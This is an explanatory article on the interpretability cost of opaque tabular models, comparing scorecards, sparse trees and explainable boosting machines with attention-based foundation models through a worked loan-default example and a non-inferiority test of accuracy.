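# The interpretability cost of attention-based and graph-based models for tabular prediction

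## What it means to explain a prediction from a table

Tabular prediction uses past records, laid out in rows and columns, to estimate an unknown value for a new record. Lenders use it to judge whether an applicant will repay a loan, and hospitals use it to judge which patients are likely to deteriorate. For a long time, the models were either simple enough to check by hand or sums of many decision trees. Neural networks built on attention, a mechanism that lets one part of the input draw on other parts with learned weights, now lead the main public benchmarks, but their predictions are much harder to explain. With a points-based scorecard, a loan officer can see why an applicant scored badly by reading down a column of numbers. Explaining an attention network's prediction requires a further calculation, which may itself be wrong.

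### Rows, features and a label

Each row of a table is one observation, such as a loan applicant, and each column is one variable with its own type and scale. The input columns are the features, and the column to be predicted is the label. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, write a row as xᵢ, a list of d features, with a label yᵢ that is one of C classes in a classification task and a continuous number in a regression task. The columns have no natural order. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, point out that two columns can be swapped without losing information, unlike the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence. The layout therefore doesn't show a model which features are related.

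A hypothetical loan applicant spends 45% of their income on debt payments (the debt ratio), has two missed payments on their credit file, earns $42,000 a year, and has a three-year-old account. The label is whether the applicant will default, which the lender can learn only by waiting. A predictor is a function f that turns the four values into a probability of default, say 24%. The lender fits f to data on past applicants whose outcomes are known, then sets a cut-off, such as refusing anyone above 15%.

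A common measure of how well f works is the AUROC, the probability that f ranks a random positive case (here a defaulter) above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(f(x⁺) > f(x⁻)) + ½ P(f(x⁺) = f(x⁻))

Three defaulters and four repayers make twelve pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. If f gives the defaulter the higher score in nine of them, the AUROC is 0.75. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted probability would leave it unchanged but make accurate estimates too low. A high AUROC is therefore not evidence that 24 in 100 applicants like this one will default.

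### From scorecards to foundation models

A scorecard assigns points to each feature value and adds them up, and a small decision tree applies a short series of yes-or-no tests. Additive models also compute a sum, but they replace the points with a learned curve for each feature and sometimes add terms for chosen pairs of features. Gradient-boosted trees, long the standard choice for tables, add up hundreds or thousands of small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it.

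Networks with feature attention, such as FT-Transformer, convert each value in a row to an embedding (a learned vector) and let the columns exchange information through several layers. Graph networks treat rows or columns as nodes and pass information along the links between them. *Can Graphs Improve Tabular Foundation Models?* (2025) gives TabGNN as an example and notes that researchers have typically applied such methods to one dataset at a time.

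Tabular foundation models depart furthest from the older practice. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) classifies them as models that predict "in context", without adjusting any parameters to the task. The lender gives the model its whole table of past applicants together with the new applicant's row, and the model returns a probability. In *TabFM*, Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026) describe one from Google with about 400 million parameters, which they trained entirely on synthetic tables. They write its prediction as f_θ(D_train, x_test), where D_train is the set of labelled rows and x_test is the new row. The same new applicant can therefore get a different probability if the lender supplies different past applicants, even though the parameters stay the same.

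### Exact and estimated explanations

Scorecards, small trees and additive models are transparent, meaning that the model's own terms exactly explain its prediction. The other families are opaque because nobody can break a prediction down by reading the parameters, so any explanation has to be an estimate. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several grounds for calling a model interpretable. A person may be able to carry out the whole calculation, as with a decision tree, or each part may have its own meaning, as in linear and additive models. In the weakest case, a person can understand only the procedure, as with a nearest-neighbour method that looks up similar rows.

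A model can meet the definition of transparency and still be too large to understand, as a tree with 4,000 leaves would be. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) observe in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* that linear models with very many variables and trees with very many nodes are hard to read in practice. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites the rule of thumb that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two.

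A global explanation describes how a model works as a whole, and a local explanation describes how it reached its output for a single row. If a bank uses a small decision tree to assess applicants, the global explanation is the tree and the local one is the path an applicant took through it. The features that matter most can differ between the two. Account age might hardly matter for most applicants but produce most of the estimated risk for someone who opened an account last week. The bank therefore cannot take its reasons for refusing an applicant from a ranking of features over all its customers.

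Local explanations usually give a contribution for each feature. For an opaque model, these are post-hoc attributions, meaning scores computed after training. A counterfactual gives the smallest change that would reverse the outcome, such as lowering the debt ratio to below 30%. The bank could also show the most similar past applicants and their outcomes. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) compares this to how doctors and lawyers check a decision against earlier cases.

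Contributions are straightforward only as long as effects add up. Suppose that a model gives the following probabilities of default, with income and account age fixed at the example applicant's values:

| | No missed payments | Two missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio 20% | 4% | 12% |
| Debt ratio 45% | 7% | 24% |

The higher debt ratio alone adds 3 points, and the missed payments alone add 8. If these effects added up, the risk would be 15%, but the model gives 24%. The remaining 9 points (24 − 7 − 12 + 4) are an interaction, an effect of two or more features together that is not the sum of their separate effects. Its size depends on the scale. Many credit models add effects on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), where the two separate effects combine to about 20%, leaving only 4 points. Giving each feature a single number also requires a rule for dividing the interaction between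 them. Shapley values, a widely used rule, would split it evenly between these two. An additive model without pair terms has no interactions on the scale where it adds effects, whereas a deep network can have interactions among all the features at once.

### Faithful to the model

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model computed, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. If the 24% came mainly from the short account history but an explanation tool ranked missed payments first, the loan officer might find the explanation convincing, and the applicant might spend a year repairing a payment record only to have the next application fail too. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They also reject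 human approval as a test of faithfulness, because a person who could judge whether the explanation matched the model would not have needed the explanation.

Rudin holds that explanations of opaque models cannot be fully faithful, because a perfect explanation would reproduce the model and make the original unnecessary. An approximation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and even one that agrees closely can rely on the wrong features. Rudin's example is predicting reoffending, where most models use age and criminal history but not race. Because race correlates with both, an explanation model could imitate the predictions well with a rule based on race. A defendant would then be told that race drove the prediction, although race was not a column in the original model's data.

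This argument is strongest against explanations of a whole model, because an explanation of one prediction does not have to reproduce the model's behavior on other inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that every approximation loses information, but they draw the milder conclusion that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. They also argue that researchers need to check claims that a model is "inherently interpretable". They cite attention weights, which some researchers took for a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on them.

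A recent hybrid model shows why such checks matter. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) combines a linear model for the whole table with a linear correction for each new row. A baseline and the feature contributions add up exactly to the score for each class. However, a tabular foundation model chooses the past rows used to fit the correction and supplies the targets for that fit. Readers can therefore inspect the final linear step but not the earlier ones, including how the applicant's features influenced the choice of rows.

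Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes the model, not the world. If two missed payments added 8 points to the estimate, paying on time would not necessarily have made this applicant a safer borrower.

### Who asks for an explanation

How much of this matters depends on who is asking. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, sort the people around a model by role. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) applies their scheme to a bank's loan-risk system, where the teller who enters the data may not be the person who makes the decision. The applicant, or "decision-subject", wants to know why the loan was refused, whether there are grounds to contest the refusal, and what to do differently. A useful answer is short and includes something the applicant can still change, such as their debt ratio, and not only past missed payments. The law often requires lenders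 to give applicants reasons, but lenders' interests differ from applicants'. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may worry that an applicant who understands the system well enough will game it.

Clinicians act on predictions about their patients, and they can compare those predictions with their own training. One senior emergency clinician quoted in *What Clinicians Want* (2019) expected staff to be nervous if a model departed from the clinical protocol and nobody knew why. A junior colleague wanted to understand how the model makes predictions so they could give feedback on conditions that affect its false positive rate. Another senior clinician remarked that people tend to assume somebody has already figured out whatever is on the computer. People who assume this need less explanation, but they also leave an unfaithful explanation unchallenged. The form of an explanation also matters.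 According to *FlagGAM* (2026), practitioners often communicate in short rules about when a risk goes up, and the curves of an additive model, though exact, do not necessarily yield such rules.

A model validator, who checks a model on behalf of the lender or a regulator, has to look beyond any single applicant and find out, for example, whether the estimated risk ever falls as missed payments rise, or whether a harmless-looking feature stands in for race or sex. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) includes detecting mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour in its catalogue of needs. Meeting this need takes a highly faithful global explanation, and it matters little whether that explanation is short.

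The developer wants similar detail to find faults in the data and improve the model. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states that ordinary users need highly readable information with few details, while developers mainly need completeness. Hong and colleagues, who interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, report that explanations also help data scientists and their colleagues trust one another's work, which is separate from trusting the model.

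### What opacity costs and what it buys

A transparent model would serve most of these people better, so an opaque one has to be justified by its accuracy. That justification has become stronger. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the October 2026 standings of TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. TabArena rates methods by Elo, a score based on head-to-head comparisons, as in chess, and fixes a default random forest at 1,000. The leader, a foundation model called Kumo-Tabular, scores 1,957. LightGBM, a leading implementation of gradient-boosted trees, reaches 1,410 after tuning and ensembling. Also tuned and ensembled, the explainable boosting machine, an additive model with selected pair terms, reaches 1,254 and linear models reach 988. Kumo-Tabular wins about 95% of its comparisons and the explainable boosting machine about 45%.

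However, Elo counts wins and ignores margins. A model that beat every rival by a thousandth of an AUROC point on every dataset would top the table, even though few banks would care about so small a gain. Rudin's position that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features could therefore be right even if the leaderboard is lopsided. The hybrid of Eisenberg and colleagues gives this view some support. Over 386 classification evaluations, it came within 1.1 percentage points of TabICLv2, the foundation model inside it. But TabICLv2 is now about 400 Elo points below the leader, so the gap between a readable model and the best available one is probably larger than that.

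A lender or a hospital needs to know what it loses when the model is opaque, how much of that it can recover afterwards, and how much accuracy it gains in return. For the example applicant, the lender needs to know which steps between the four values and the 24% are hidden, how far a post-hoc attribution can reconstruct them and with what error, and whether a more accurate model would change enough lending decisions to justify the effort of defending it.

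## Fitting a transparent model first

The useful baseline for measuring the gain from an opaque model is the best transparent model that the lender can fit to the same rows and columns. A tabular foundation model will look impressive beside a scorecard from 2010, but a modern transparent model might deliver most of the same improvement. Fitting one usually takes minutes with current software, and a lender who finds it accurate enough can stop there.

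### Scorecards

Behind a typical credit scorecard is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features on the log-odds scale:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_d x_d

Here p is the probability of default, and the coefficient b_j is the change in log-odds when feature j rises by one unit, whatever the values of the other features. Greenwell, in *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package*, describes such coefficients as exact explanations of the model's output. To turn the coefficients into points, the lender rescales the log-odds and rounds. If every 20 points double the odds, one unit of log-odds equals 20/ln 2, or about 29 points, and a contribution of 0.9 becomes 26 points. Rounding changes the predictions slightly, but the lender then uses the rounded points as the model, so they still explain its output exactly.

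A straight line is a poor fit for the effects of many features. On a credit file, for example, the first missed payment may be stronger evidence of an applicant's risk than the fifth. Scorecard builders handle this by dividing each feature into ranges and assigning points to each range, so that a debt ratio of 30–40% gets a different number of points from one of 40–50%. But someone has to choose the ranges, and the scorecard has no interactions unless its builder adds them by hand.

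### Optimal sparse trees

A small decision tree can represent interactions between features because each question depends on the answers before it. The usual algorithm builds the tree greedily, picking the best single question for the whole table, then the best question within each branch, and never revisiting an earlier choice. It can miss two features that matter only in combination, since neither looks useful alone.

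Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees (GOSDT) is a method that searches over whole trees instead. It minimises

error rate + λ × number of leaves

where λ is the price of a leaf. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct at least one prediction in a hundred to earn its place. There are far too many possible trees to try them all, so the algorithm calculates the best score that any completion of a partial tree could reach, and discards the partial tree if a better complete one already exists. When the search finishes, no other tree scores better on the training data. That guarantee covers only the yes-or-no questions the lender supplied, such as whether income exceeds $40,000, and it doesn't extend to new applicants. Billa and colleagues note that recent versions use an opaque ensemble to guide the search, which saves a lot of computation. The finished tree is no less readable for that.

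Billa and colleagues found that GOSDT produced much smaller trees than the greedy algorithm with comparable accuracy, but took about 100 times as long to train. They call this an "interpretability tax". The extra time hardly matters to a lender who fits one tree every quarter, because greedy trees are among the fastest models to fit and even 100 times as long is tolerable. It matters more to someone who has to refit the tree hundreds of times, for instance to tune λ or to check whether a slightly different sample gives a different tree.

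### Additive models

Statisticians call the additive models described earlier generalized additive models (GAMs). With pair terms included, the formula is

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

E[y] is the expected label, which for default is p. The link function g sets the scale on which effects add up, usually log-odds for a yes-or-no label. Each shape function f_j turns one feature's value into a contribution, and the second sum runs over chosen pairs of features. Software normally centres the shape functions so that each averages zero over the training data, and contributions are then measured from the baseline b₀. If all the shape functions are straight lines and there are no pairs, the formula reduces to logistic regression.

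It is not always obvious when a pair term is necessary. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) gives the example F = log(x₁²x₃) + x₂x₃. The log term equals 2 log x₁ + log x₃, so two separate curves can represent it perfectly even though it multiplies x₁ and x₃. Only x₂x₃ needs a pair term. Lou and colleagues stopped at pairs because a person can still view a pair term as a heat map, with one feature on each axis.

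The first GAMs date from 1986. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) describes how statisticians built them from smooth splines and fitted them by cycling through the features, refitting each curve from scratch to what the other curves left unexplained. In 2012 Lou and others replaced the splines with small boosted trees, which add to each curve a little at a time. Trees produce steps, so these curves can represent sudden changes in risk.

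### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is the best-known descendant of that work. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released it in *InterpretML*, an open-source Python package from Microsoft.

The algorithm first sorts the values of each continuous feature into bins. Lou and colleagues used 256 bins with equal numbers of rows, and InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* page now lists 1,024 as the default maximum. The algorithm then treats all debt ratios in the same bin alike.

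Boosting then starts by giving every applicant the same prediction, say 12% if that is the share of past applicants who defaulted. The algorithm fits a small tree to the errors using only the first feature, debt ratio. By default the tree has two leaves, so it makes one cut. If it cuts at a debt ratio of 40%, and 20% of applicants above the cut defaulted, the model has underestimated their risk by 8 percentage points. A full step would add 0.08/(0.12 × 0.88), or about 0.76, to their log-odds, but the default learning rate of 0.015 reduces that to 0.011. The algorithm adds this small step to the debt-ratio curve, updates the errors, and does the same for missed payments, income and account age in turn before returning to debt ratio. If no other feature accounts for the difference, the contribution of a high debt ratio will settle near 0.6 after many rounds, which raises the prediction to 20%.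 Training stops when the error on held-out rows no longer improves.

The algorithm takes small steps because if it fitted debt ratio completely before looking at anything else, it would attribute to debt ratio every effect that debt ratio shares with income. Nori and colleagues explain that with a very low learning rate, the order of the features doesn't matter. Restricting each tree to one feature matters even more. Ordinary gradient-boosted trees can test several features along one branch and so pick up interactions among them. In an EBM, thousands of trees that use only debt ratio add up to a single step function of debt ratio, which the software stores as a table with one number per bin. The table is in effect a scorecard column with up to a thousand rows, whose ranges nobody had to choose.

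The default procedure has been more complicated since February 2024. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* page, the software now mixes greedy steps into the cycle and begins with heavily regularised rounds that set the basic shape of each curve. These changes can improve accuracy but can also alter the curves. A bank that upgrades the package and refits on the same data may therefore have to explain to a validator why the curves changed.

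After fitting the single-feature curves, an EBM can add pairs of features. In the procedure Caruana (2020) describes in a tutorial, the algorithm freezes the curves, computes the residuals, and ranks the pairs by how well they fit those residuals, and the user decides how many to add. The number of pairs grows from six with four features to 4,950 with 100, so the ranking has to be quick. Lou and colleagues' method, FAST, places one cut on each of the two features, which divides the rows into four quadrants. It predicts the mean residual in each quadrant, tries all the positions of the cuts, and scores the pair by how much the best position reduces the squared error. It keeps running totals over the bins so that it doesn't have to scan the data again for each position. The EBM then boosts the chosen pairs in the same slow cycle as the single features.

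In one test on 10,000 synthetic rows with 11 real interactions, FAST ranked ten of them at the top and the eleventh below a false one. This took about 10 seconds, including fitting the additive model, while the most accurate rival took almost a week. But FAST is less accurate when data are scarce. With 100 features, Lou and colleagues needed a million rows or more to get an average precision above 0.7 (1 means every true pair ranked above every false one). A hospital with 5,000 patients and 100 measurements should therefore treat the selected pairs as suggestions.

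The last component is bagging, in which the software repeats the whole fit on different subsamples, 14 by default for classification, and averages the resulting curves. Averaging reduces sampling noise, and the spread between the repeats gives each curve error bars. From a wide bar over debt ratios above 80%, a validator can infer that the lender has had few such applicants.

This repetition makes an EBM slower to train than most simple models, but not slow. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) reports that fitting one to Adult Income, a standard census dataset, took 240 seconds with default settings and 26 seconds after tuning, with practically the same AUROC.

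### The score of one applicant

Suppose that the lender fits an EBM and scores the applicant from the previous section:

| Term | Applicant's value | Contribution (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | | −2.0 |
| Debt ratio | 45% | +0.6 |
| Missed payments | 2 | +0.9 |
| Income | $42,000 | −0.3 |
| Account age | 3 years | +0.2 |
| Debt ratio with missed payments | 45%, 2 | +0.3 |
| **Total** | | **−0.3** |

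The probability of default is 1/(1 + e^0.3), or about 43%. The earlier hypothetical model gave the same person 24%. Models can differ like this even when their overall accuracy is similar.

The table explains the prediction by showing how it was calculated. Missed payments raised the score most, followed by debt ratio. The interaction between the two raised it further, and income lowered it. Nothing else entered the prediction. According to InterpretML's documentation, summing the term scores and the intercept and then applying the inverse link gives the same result as calling the prediction function. A post-hoc attribution can also add up to the prediction, but the model doesn't compute its prediction from that sum.

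We can also look up what would happen without the missed payments. If the curve gives −0.2 for a clean record, and the pair term gives −0.1 for a clean record with a 45% debt ratio, the total falls to −1.8 and the probability to 14%, just under the lender's 15% cut-off.

As with the earlier interaction, the size of an effect depends on the scale. The pair term's 0.3 raises this applicant's probability from 35% to 43%, but it would raise the probability for someone at the intercept only from 12% to 15%. A loan officer who wants percentage points therefore needs a rule for converting the table's values.

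Pair terms need their own convention, because without one, two people could write down the same model and give an applicant different reasons. For example, the lender could add 0.2 to the missed-payments curve for everyone with two missed payments and subtract 0.2 from the pair term for the same people. This applicant's two entries would become +1.1 and +0.1, and no prediction would change. *NODE-GAM* (Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg, 2021) uses "purification", which moves as much as possible out of the pair terms and into the single-feature curves.

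### Neural additive models and GAMformer

Additive models can also use neural networks instead of trees. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network, which takes only that feature as input and outputs its contribution, and trains all the networks together. Chang and colleagues point out that the original design has no pair terms, needs many networks when there are many features, and requires users to train tens to hundreds of models and average them. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) reduces the burden by having all features share one set of basis functions, which each feature's shape function combines with its own weights.

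Chang and colleagues propose NODE-GAM, which modifies an opaque network called NODE to remove its ability to mix features. NODE consists of layers of decision trees with soft cuts, which allow training by gradient descent, and each tree can use a weighted blend of all the features. Chang and colleagues gradually sharpen this blend during training until each tree uses a single feature. They make every level of a tree use that same feature, and they let one tree pass its output to another only if both use the same feature. For pair terms, they allow two features per tree, and the network selects the pairs during training without a separate ranking step.

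One version of NODE-GAM also uses attention to weight the earlier trees that feed into a later one. It stays transparent because the weights can connect only trees that share a feature. Attention networks are therefore hard to read because they mix columns, which models can also do without attention.

For a lender with a table of moderate size, these networks offer little advantage over an EBM, and Chang and colleagues report similar accuracy on such data. But the networks can handle very large tables because they train in small batches on graphics processors, and they can learn from unlabelled rows before training on labelled ones. A hospital with a million records but only a few thousand confirmed diagnoses might find that useful.

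GAMformer is a tabular foundation model for generalized additive models (GAMs), and *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* describes it as the first. Its pretrained network takes the table of past applicants and outputs a shape function for each feature in one forward pass. Each prediction is a sum of values from those functions.

Transparency, as defined here, concerns the path from an applicant's values to the score, and in GAMformer that path is a sum. How the large network produced the curves is opaque, but nobody traces the thousands of boosting steps behind an EBM either. The hybrid model of Eisenberg and colleagues is less transparent by this definition, because an opaque network takes part in every new prediction. GAMformer's user does lose a training procedure simple enough to audit. If a curve has an odd dip, the cause could be the lender's data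 or something left over from pretraining, and comparing the curve with an EBM's is a sensible check.

### Where transparency runs out

Correlated features cause the most trouble because the output still looks clear. Suppose the lender adds a fifth column, the number of accounts ever in arrears, which nearly duplicates missed payments. The EBM's slow cycle will tend to split the effect between them, so the +0.9 might become +0.45 and +0.45. The prediction stays at 43%, but debt ratio, at +0.6, is now the largest contribution. Both tables are exact explanations of their models, and the data can't determine which split is right. Statisticians call the general problem concurvity, and *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) adds a penalty against it when training neural additive models. The penalty can make the split more stable, but it doesn't establish whether missed payments matter more than arrears.

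Correlation between features can also hide a fault. A validator might require that estimated risk never fall as missed payments rise, and the software can impose this rule during fitting. InterpretML advises against this because boosting may compensate through a correlated feature, such as arrears. The missed-payments curve would then look correct while the arrears curve offset part of its effect.

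Correlated features can also produce false interactions. If x₁ truly interacts with x₂, and x₆ is closely correlated with x₁, then x₆ will appear to interact with x₂ as well. Lou and colleagues tested this with a correlation of 0.95 and found that FAST selected the false pair, although the pair's weight shrank quickly once boosting began. They concluded that a few spurious pairs do little harm. Charran (2023) is more concerned, warning in *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance* that redundant features produce spurious interactions in EBMs and that one feature can dominate all the pairs.

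An EBM can also have too many terms to read. Greenwell's EBM for an insurance dataset with 85 features has 162 terms, 77 of them pairs. With InterpretML's current default for classification, three pairs per feature, the same dataset would produce 340 terms, 255 of them pairs. Each pair is a heat map with up to 64 × 64 cells, so a loan officer won't study them all. According to InterpretML, accuracy in regression is best with 25 to 50 pairs per feature, but that is usually too many to interpret. So the choice between accuracy and readability arises even within one family of transparent models.

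Pruning helps. Dahlmann, Greenwell and Dhoble (2023), in *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity*, fitted an EBM to 369 features of patients with ALS, a disease of the motor neurons, to predict how fast they would decline. The model had 379 terms. They then gave each term a weight β_j and chose the weights to minimise

Σ (y − β₀ − Σ β_j f_j)² + λ Σ |β_j|

where the first sum runs over patients. This is the LASSO, whose penalty on absolute size pushes many weights to exactly zero. Only 19 terms survived, and the error barely changed. Dahlmann and colleagues picked λ by the error on their test set, so the figure for the smaller model is probably a little flattering, but a cut of 95% leaves room for that.

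The remaining terms are still awkward to explain. All ten pairs involve Onset.Delta, which records when symptoms began. The model no longer has a curve for Onset.Delta alone, so a clinician who wants to know how time since onset affects the prediction has to combine ten heat maps. This looks much like the dominance that Charran describes.

Decision trees become harder to interpret as they get deeper. Billa and colleagues allowed at most six levels, which limits a tree to 64 leaves, but a tree with twelve levels can have 4,096. An applicant can still follow the twelve tests on their own path through the deeper tree, but a validator cannot check every path by eye.

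Finally, a model is only as understandable as its input features. One of the 19 surviving terms in the ALS model pairs Onset.Delta with a feature called "meansquares.slope.weight". The term's contribution to a prediction can be read exactly, but few patients or doctors could say what the term means. An EBM trained on a neural network's embeddings would still be additive, but nobody could say what its inputs represent.

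Even a familiar column can mislead if it is calculated from another. The example applicant's debt ratio is annual debt payments divided by income, so income affects the score through both columns. The applicant earns $42,000 a year and has a debt ratio of 45%, which means $18,900 in payments. If those payments stayed the same, a raise to $50,000 would cut the debt ratio to about 38%, changing the debt-ratio term and the pair term as well as the income term. The −0.3 beside "income" in the table is correct for the income term alone, so it is the wrong answer for an applicant who asks how much their income counted.

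## Measuring the accuracy a transparent model gives up

A lender that has fitted an EBM or a scorecard can find out what an opaque model would add by training one on the same records and comparing the two on applicants left out of training. Public benchmarks give some idea of what to expect, but they average over dozens of datasets that may not resemble the lender's own. A careless comparison can produce a false gap in performance or hide a real one. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models, moving gradually to more complex ones, and carefully measuring how each performs.

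### Splits and tuning

Both models should train on the same rows and predict the same test rows, since one random split can be easier than another. The split should also match the way the lender will use the model. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces the BeyondArena benchmark, gives the example of two people with the same table of transactions. One wants to find past frauds to investigate and can hold out rows at random. The other wants to stop new frauds as they happen, so must train on earlier transactions and test on later ones. For the second person, a random split would overstate accuracy because a model could exploit patterns specific to the period the test rows came from.

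Lenders are in the second position, since they score future applicants. A hospital group that plans to use a model at a new site has a similar problem, and should keep all the patients from any one site on the same side of the split. The choice of split can change which model performs best. *Beyond IID* reports that, on two datasets with groups of this kind, model rankings from random splits correlated only 0.49 and 0.60 with those from proper splits, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

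Unequal tuning also distorts the comparison. In the October 2026 TabArena standings that Cheng and colleagues reproduce, an EBM is slightly ahead of LightGBM when both use default settings, at 1,192 Elo to 1,184. After tuning and ensembling (averaging the predictions of several configurations), LightGBM leads by 156 points. A lender that tried both packages with default settings would probably conclude that the transparent model gave up no accuracy. Billa and colleagues describe a mistake that instead made the EBM look worse. An earlier study had found that IGANN, a neural additive model, could beat the EBM, but its search settings had fixed the EBM's number of pair terms at zero. When Billa and colleagues tuned both models, the EBM was often stronger.

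Ensembling also raises a problem specific to transparent models. If a lender averages the probabilities from several EBMs, the result is no longer a sum of curves on the log-odds scale. The lender can average the log-odds instead, which keeps the model additive, or use a single tuned configuration, which lowers the TabArena rating by about 34 Elo points.

### A margin fixed in advance

A lender that finds no statistically significant difference between two models hasn't shown that they are equally good, because its test set may be too small to reveal a difference. If such a finding were enough to justify keeping the EBM, anyone who wanted to keep it could test the models on very few applicants.

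A non-inferiority test avoids this. Medical researchers use such tests to check that a new treatment is not much worse than an established one. The lender first defines

Δ = AUROC(opaque model) − AUROC(transparent model)

and chooses a margin m, the smallest loss of accuracy that it would find unacceptable. The starting assumption is that the transparent model is too inaccurate, so Δ ≥ m. The lender rejects this assumption only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for Δ lies below m. With a small test set the interval is wide, and the transparent model fails the test unless it does very well.

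The margin should come from the lender's costs. Suppose that validating and defending an opaque model costs an extra $100,000 a year, and that each default costs $4,000. The opaque model then has to prevent 25 more defaults a year to cover its extra cost. The lender can use its past data to estimate the corresponding difference in AUROC at its usual approval rate, say 0.02. It has to write this number down before it sees any results, because once the EBM has scored 0.023 lower, it is easy to find reasons to tolerate a loss of 0.025.

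Suppose next that the lender tests both models on 4,000 recent applicants, 480 of whom defaulted. The EBM has an AUROC of 0.780 and the opaque model 0.788. To get the interval, the lender draws 4,000 applicants from the test set with replacement, computes Δ for that sample, and repeats this a few thousand times. Each sample contains the same applicants for both models, so much of the sampling variation cancels out. If 5% of the values of Δ fall below 0.001 and 5% lie above 0.015, the lender can conclude that the opaque model is more accurate but that the difference is too small to matter. With only 1,000 test applicants, the interval would be about twice as wide and its upper end would be about 0.022, so the lender could not conclude that the EBM was good enough.

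This calculation treats the two fitted models as fixed, so it omits the variation from training them on different applicants. The lender can check for this variation by repeating the comparison with several earlier cut-off dates. It should not run an ordinary t-test on the results of cross-validation folds. *Position* (Oh, 2026) cites earlier work showing that such tests find false differences too often. The folds share most of their training data, so their results are not independent and the confidence interval comes out too narrow. In a non-inferiority test, this would make it too easy to conclude that the EBM is non-inferior.

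### Features that leak the outcome

A leak is information in the features that the lender would not have had when it made its decision. For example, a "date of last contact" column partly records the label if the collections department updates it when a borrower stops paying. A leak can hide a real gap between two models by raising both to an AUROC of, say, 0.99. It can also create a false gap, for example when the leak appears only in a combination of three columns, which a neural network may detect but an EBM with pair terms can't.

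The basic check is to find out when each value entered the database and remove any recorded after the decision. The lender can also refit both models without any column that seems too predictive. The EBM can help find leaking columns even if the lender plans to deploy the opaque model, because their curves are often conspicuously steep.

### Rudin's argument from many good models

Rudin's best-known reason for expecting a small gap, in the paper that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2019, concerns how many good models a dataset allows. Let L(f) be the error of model f, and L* the lowest error that any model under consideration achieves. The near-best models are those with

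L(f) ≤ L* + ε

for some small tolerance ε. Rudin uses the name "Rashomon set" for this collection, after the film in which several witnesses give different accounts of the same event. When data are limited and outcomes are noisy, many different models fit almost equally well, so the set is large. A large set of varied models will often include at least one that a person can understand. That model would be both accurate and transparent, although nobody may have looked for it.

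Very different algorithms tend to reach similar accuracy on the same table, and Rudin infers from this that such sets are often large. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats the observation and calls the choice between an accurate black box and a less accurate interpretable model a false dichotomy. It also notes that most benchmarks use static datasets, which nobody cleans or revises after seeing a model's results. In practice, an analyst who can read a model may notice an error in the data, correct it and fit a better model, an advantage of transparency that these benchmarks don't measure.

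Older work also supports this view. *General Pitfalls* cites a finding by Hand, from more than 15 years earlier, that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones. Whether 90% is enough depends on the application. If we measure predictive power as AUROC above 0.5, a simple model with 90% of the power of a complex model scoring 0.80 would score 0.77. That difference of 0.03 exceeds the lender's margin of 0.02.

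The main weakness of Rudin's argument is the word "often", because a set can contain many accurate models without containing a simple one. Suppose a table has ten independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes, and the label is 1 if the number of yeses is odd. No single feature or pair of features carries any information about the label, so an EBM with pair terms can do no better than chance. A decision tree would need 1,024 leaves. Many differently trained neural networks might still learn the pattern, given enough rows. A short rule predicts the label perfectly, but the analyst would have to think of counting the yeses. Real data are rarely this difficult for simple models.

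The evidence that algorithms perform similarly also predates tabular foundation models. Rudin was writing about logistic regression, forests, boosted trees and neural networks trained on one table at a time. Tabular foundation models also use information from pretraining, so similar accuracy among the older methods does not imply that the newer ones will match them.

If many models are about equally good, the lender has another problem, because they can treat the same applicant differently. One hypothetical model gave the example applicant a 24% risk of default, and another gave 43%. Finding a transparent model in the set doesn't show that its reasons are the right ones.

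### Comparisons of additive models

*Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct support for Rudin's view. The researchers compared seven additive models with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. Extensive tuning and cross-validation took 68,500 runs, or about 245 for each model on each dataset. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability.

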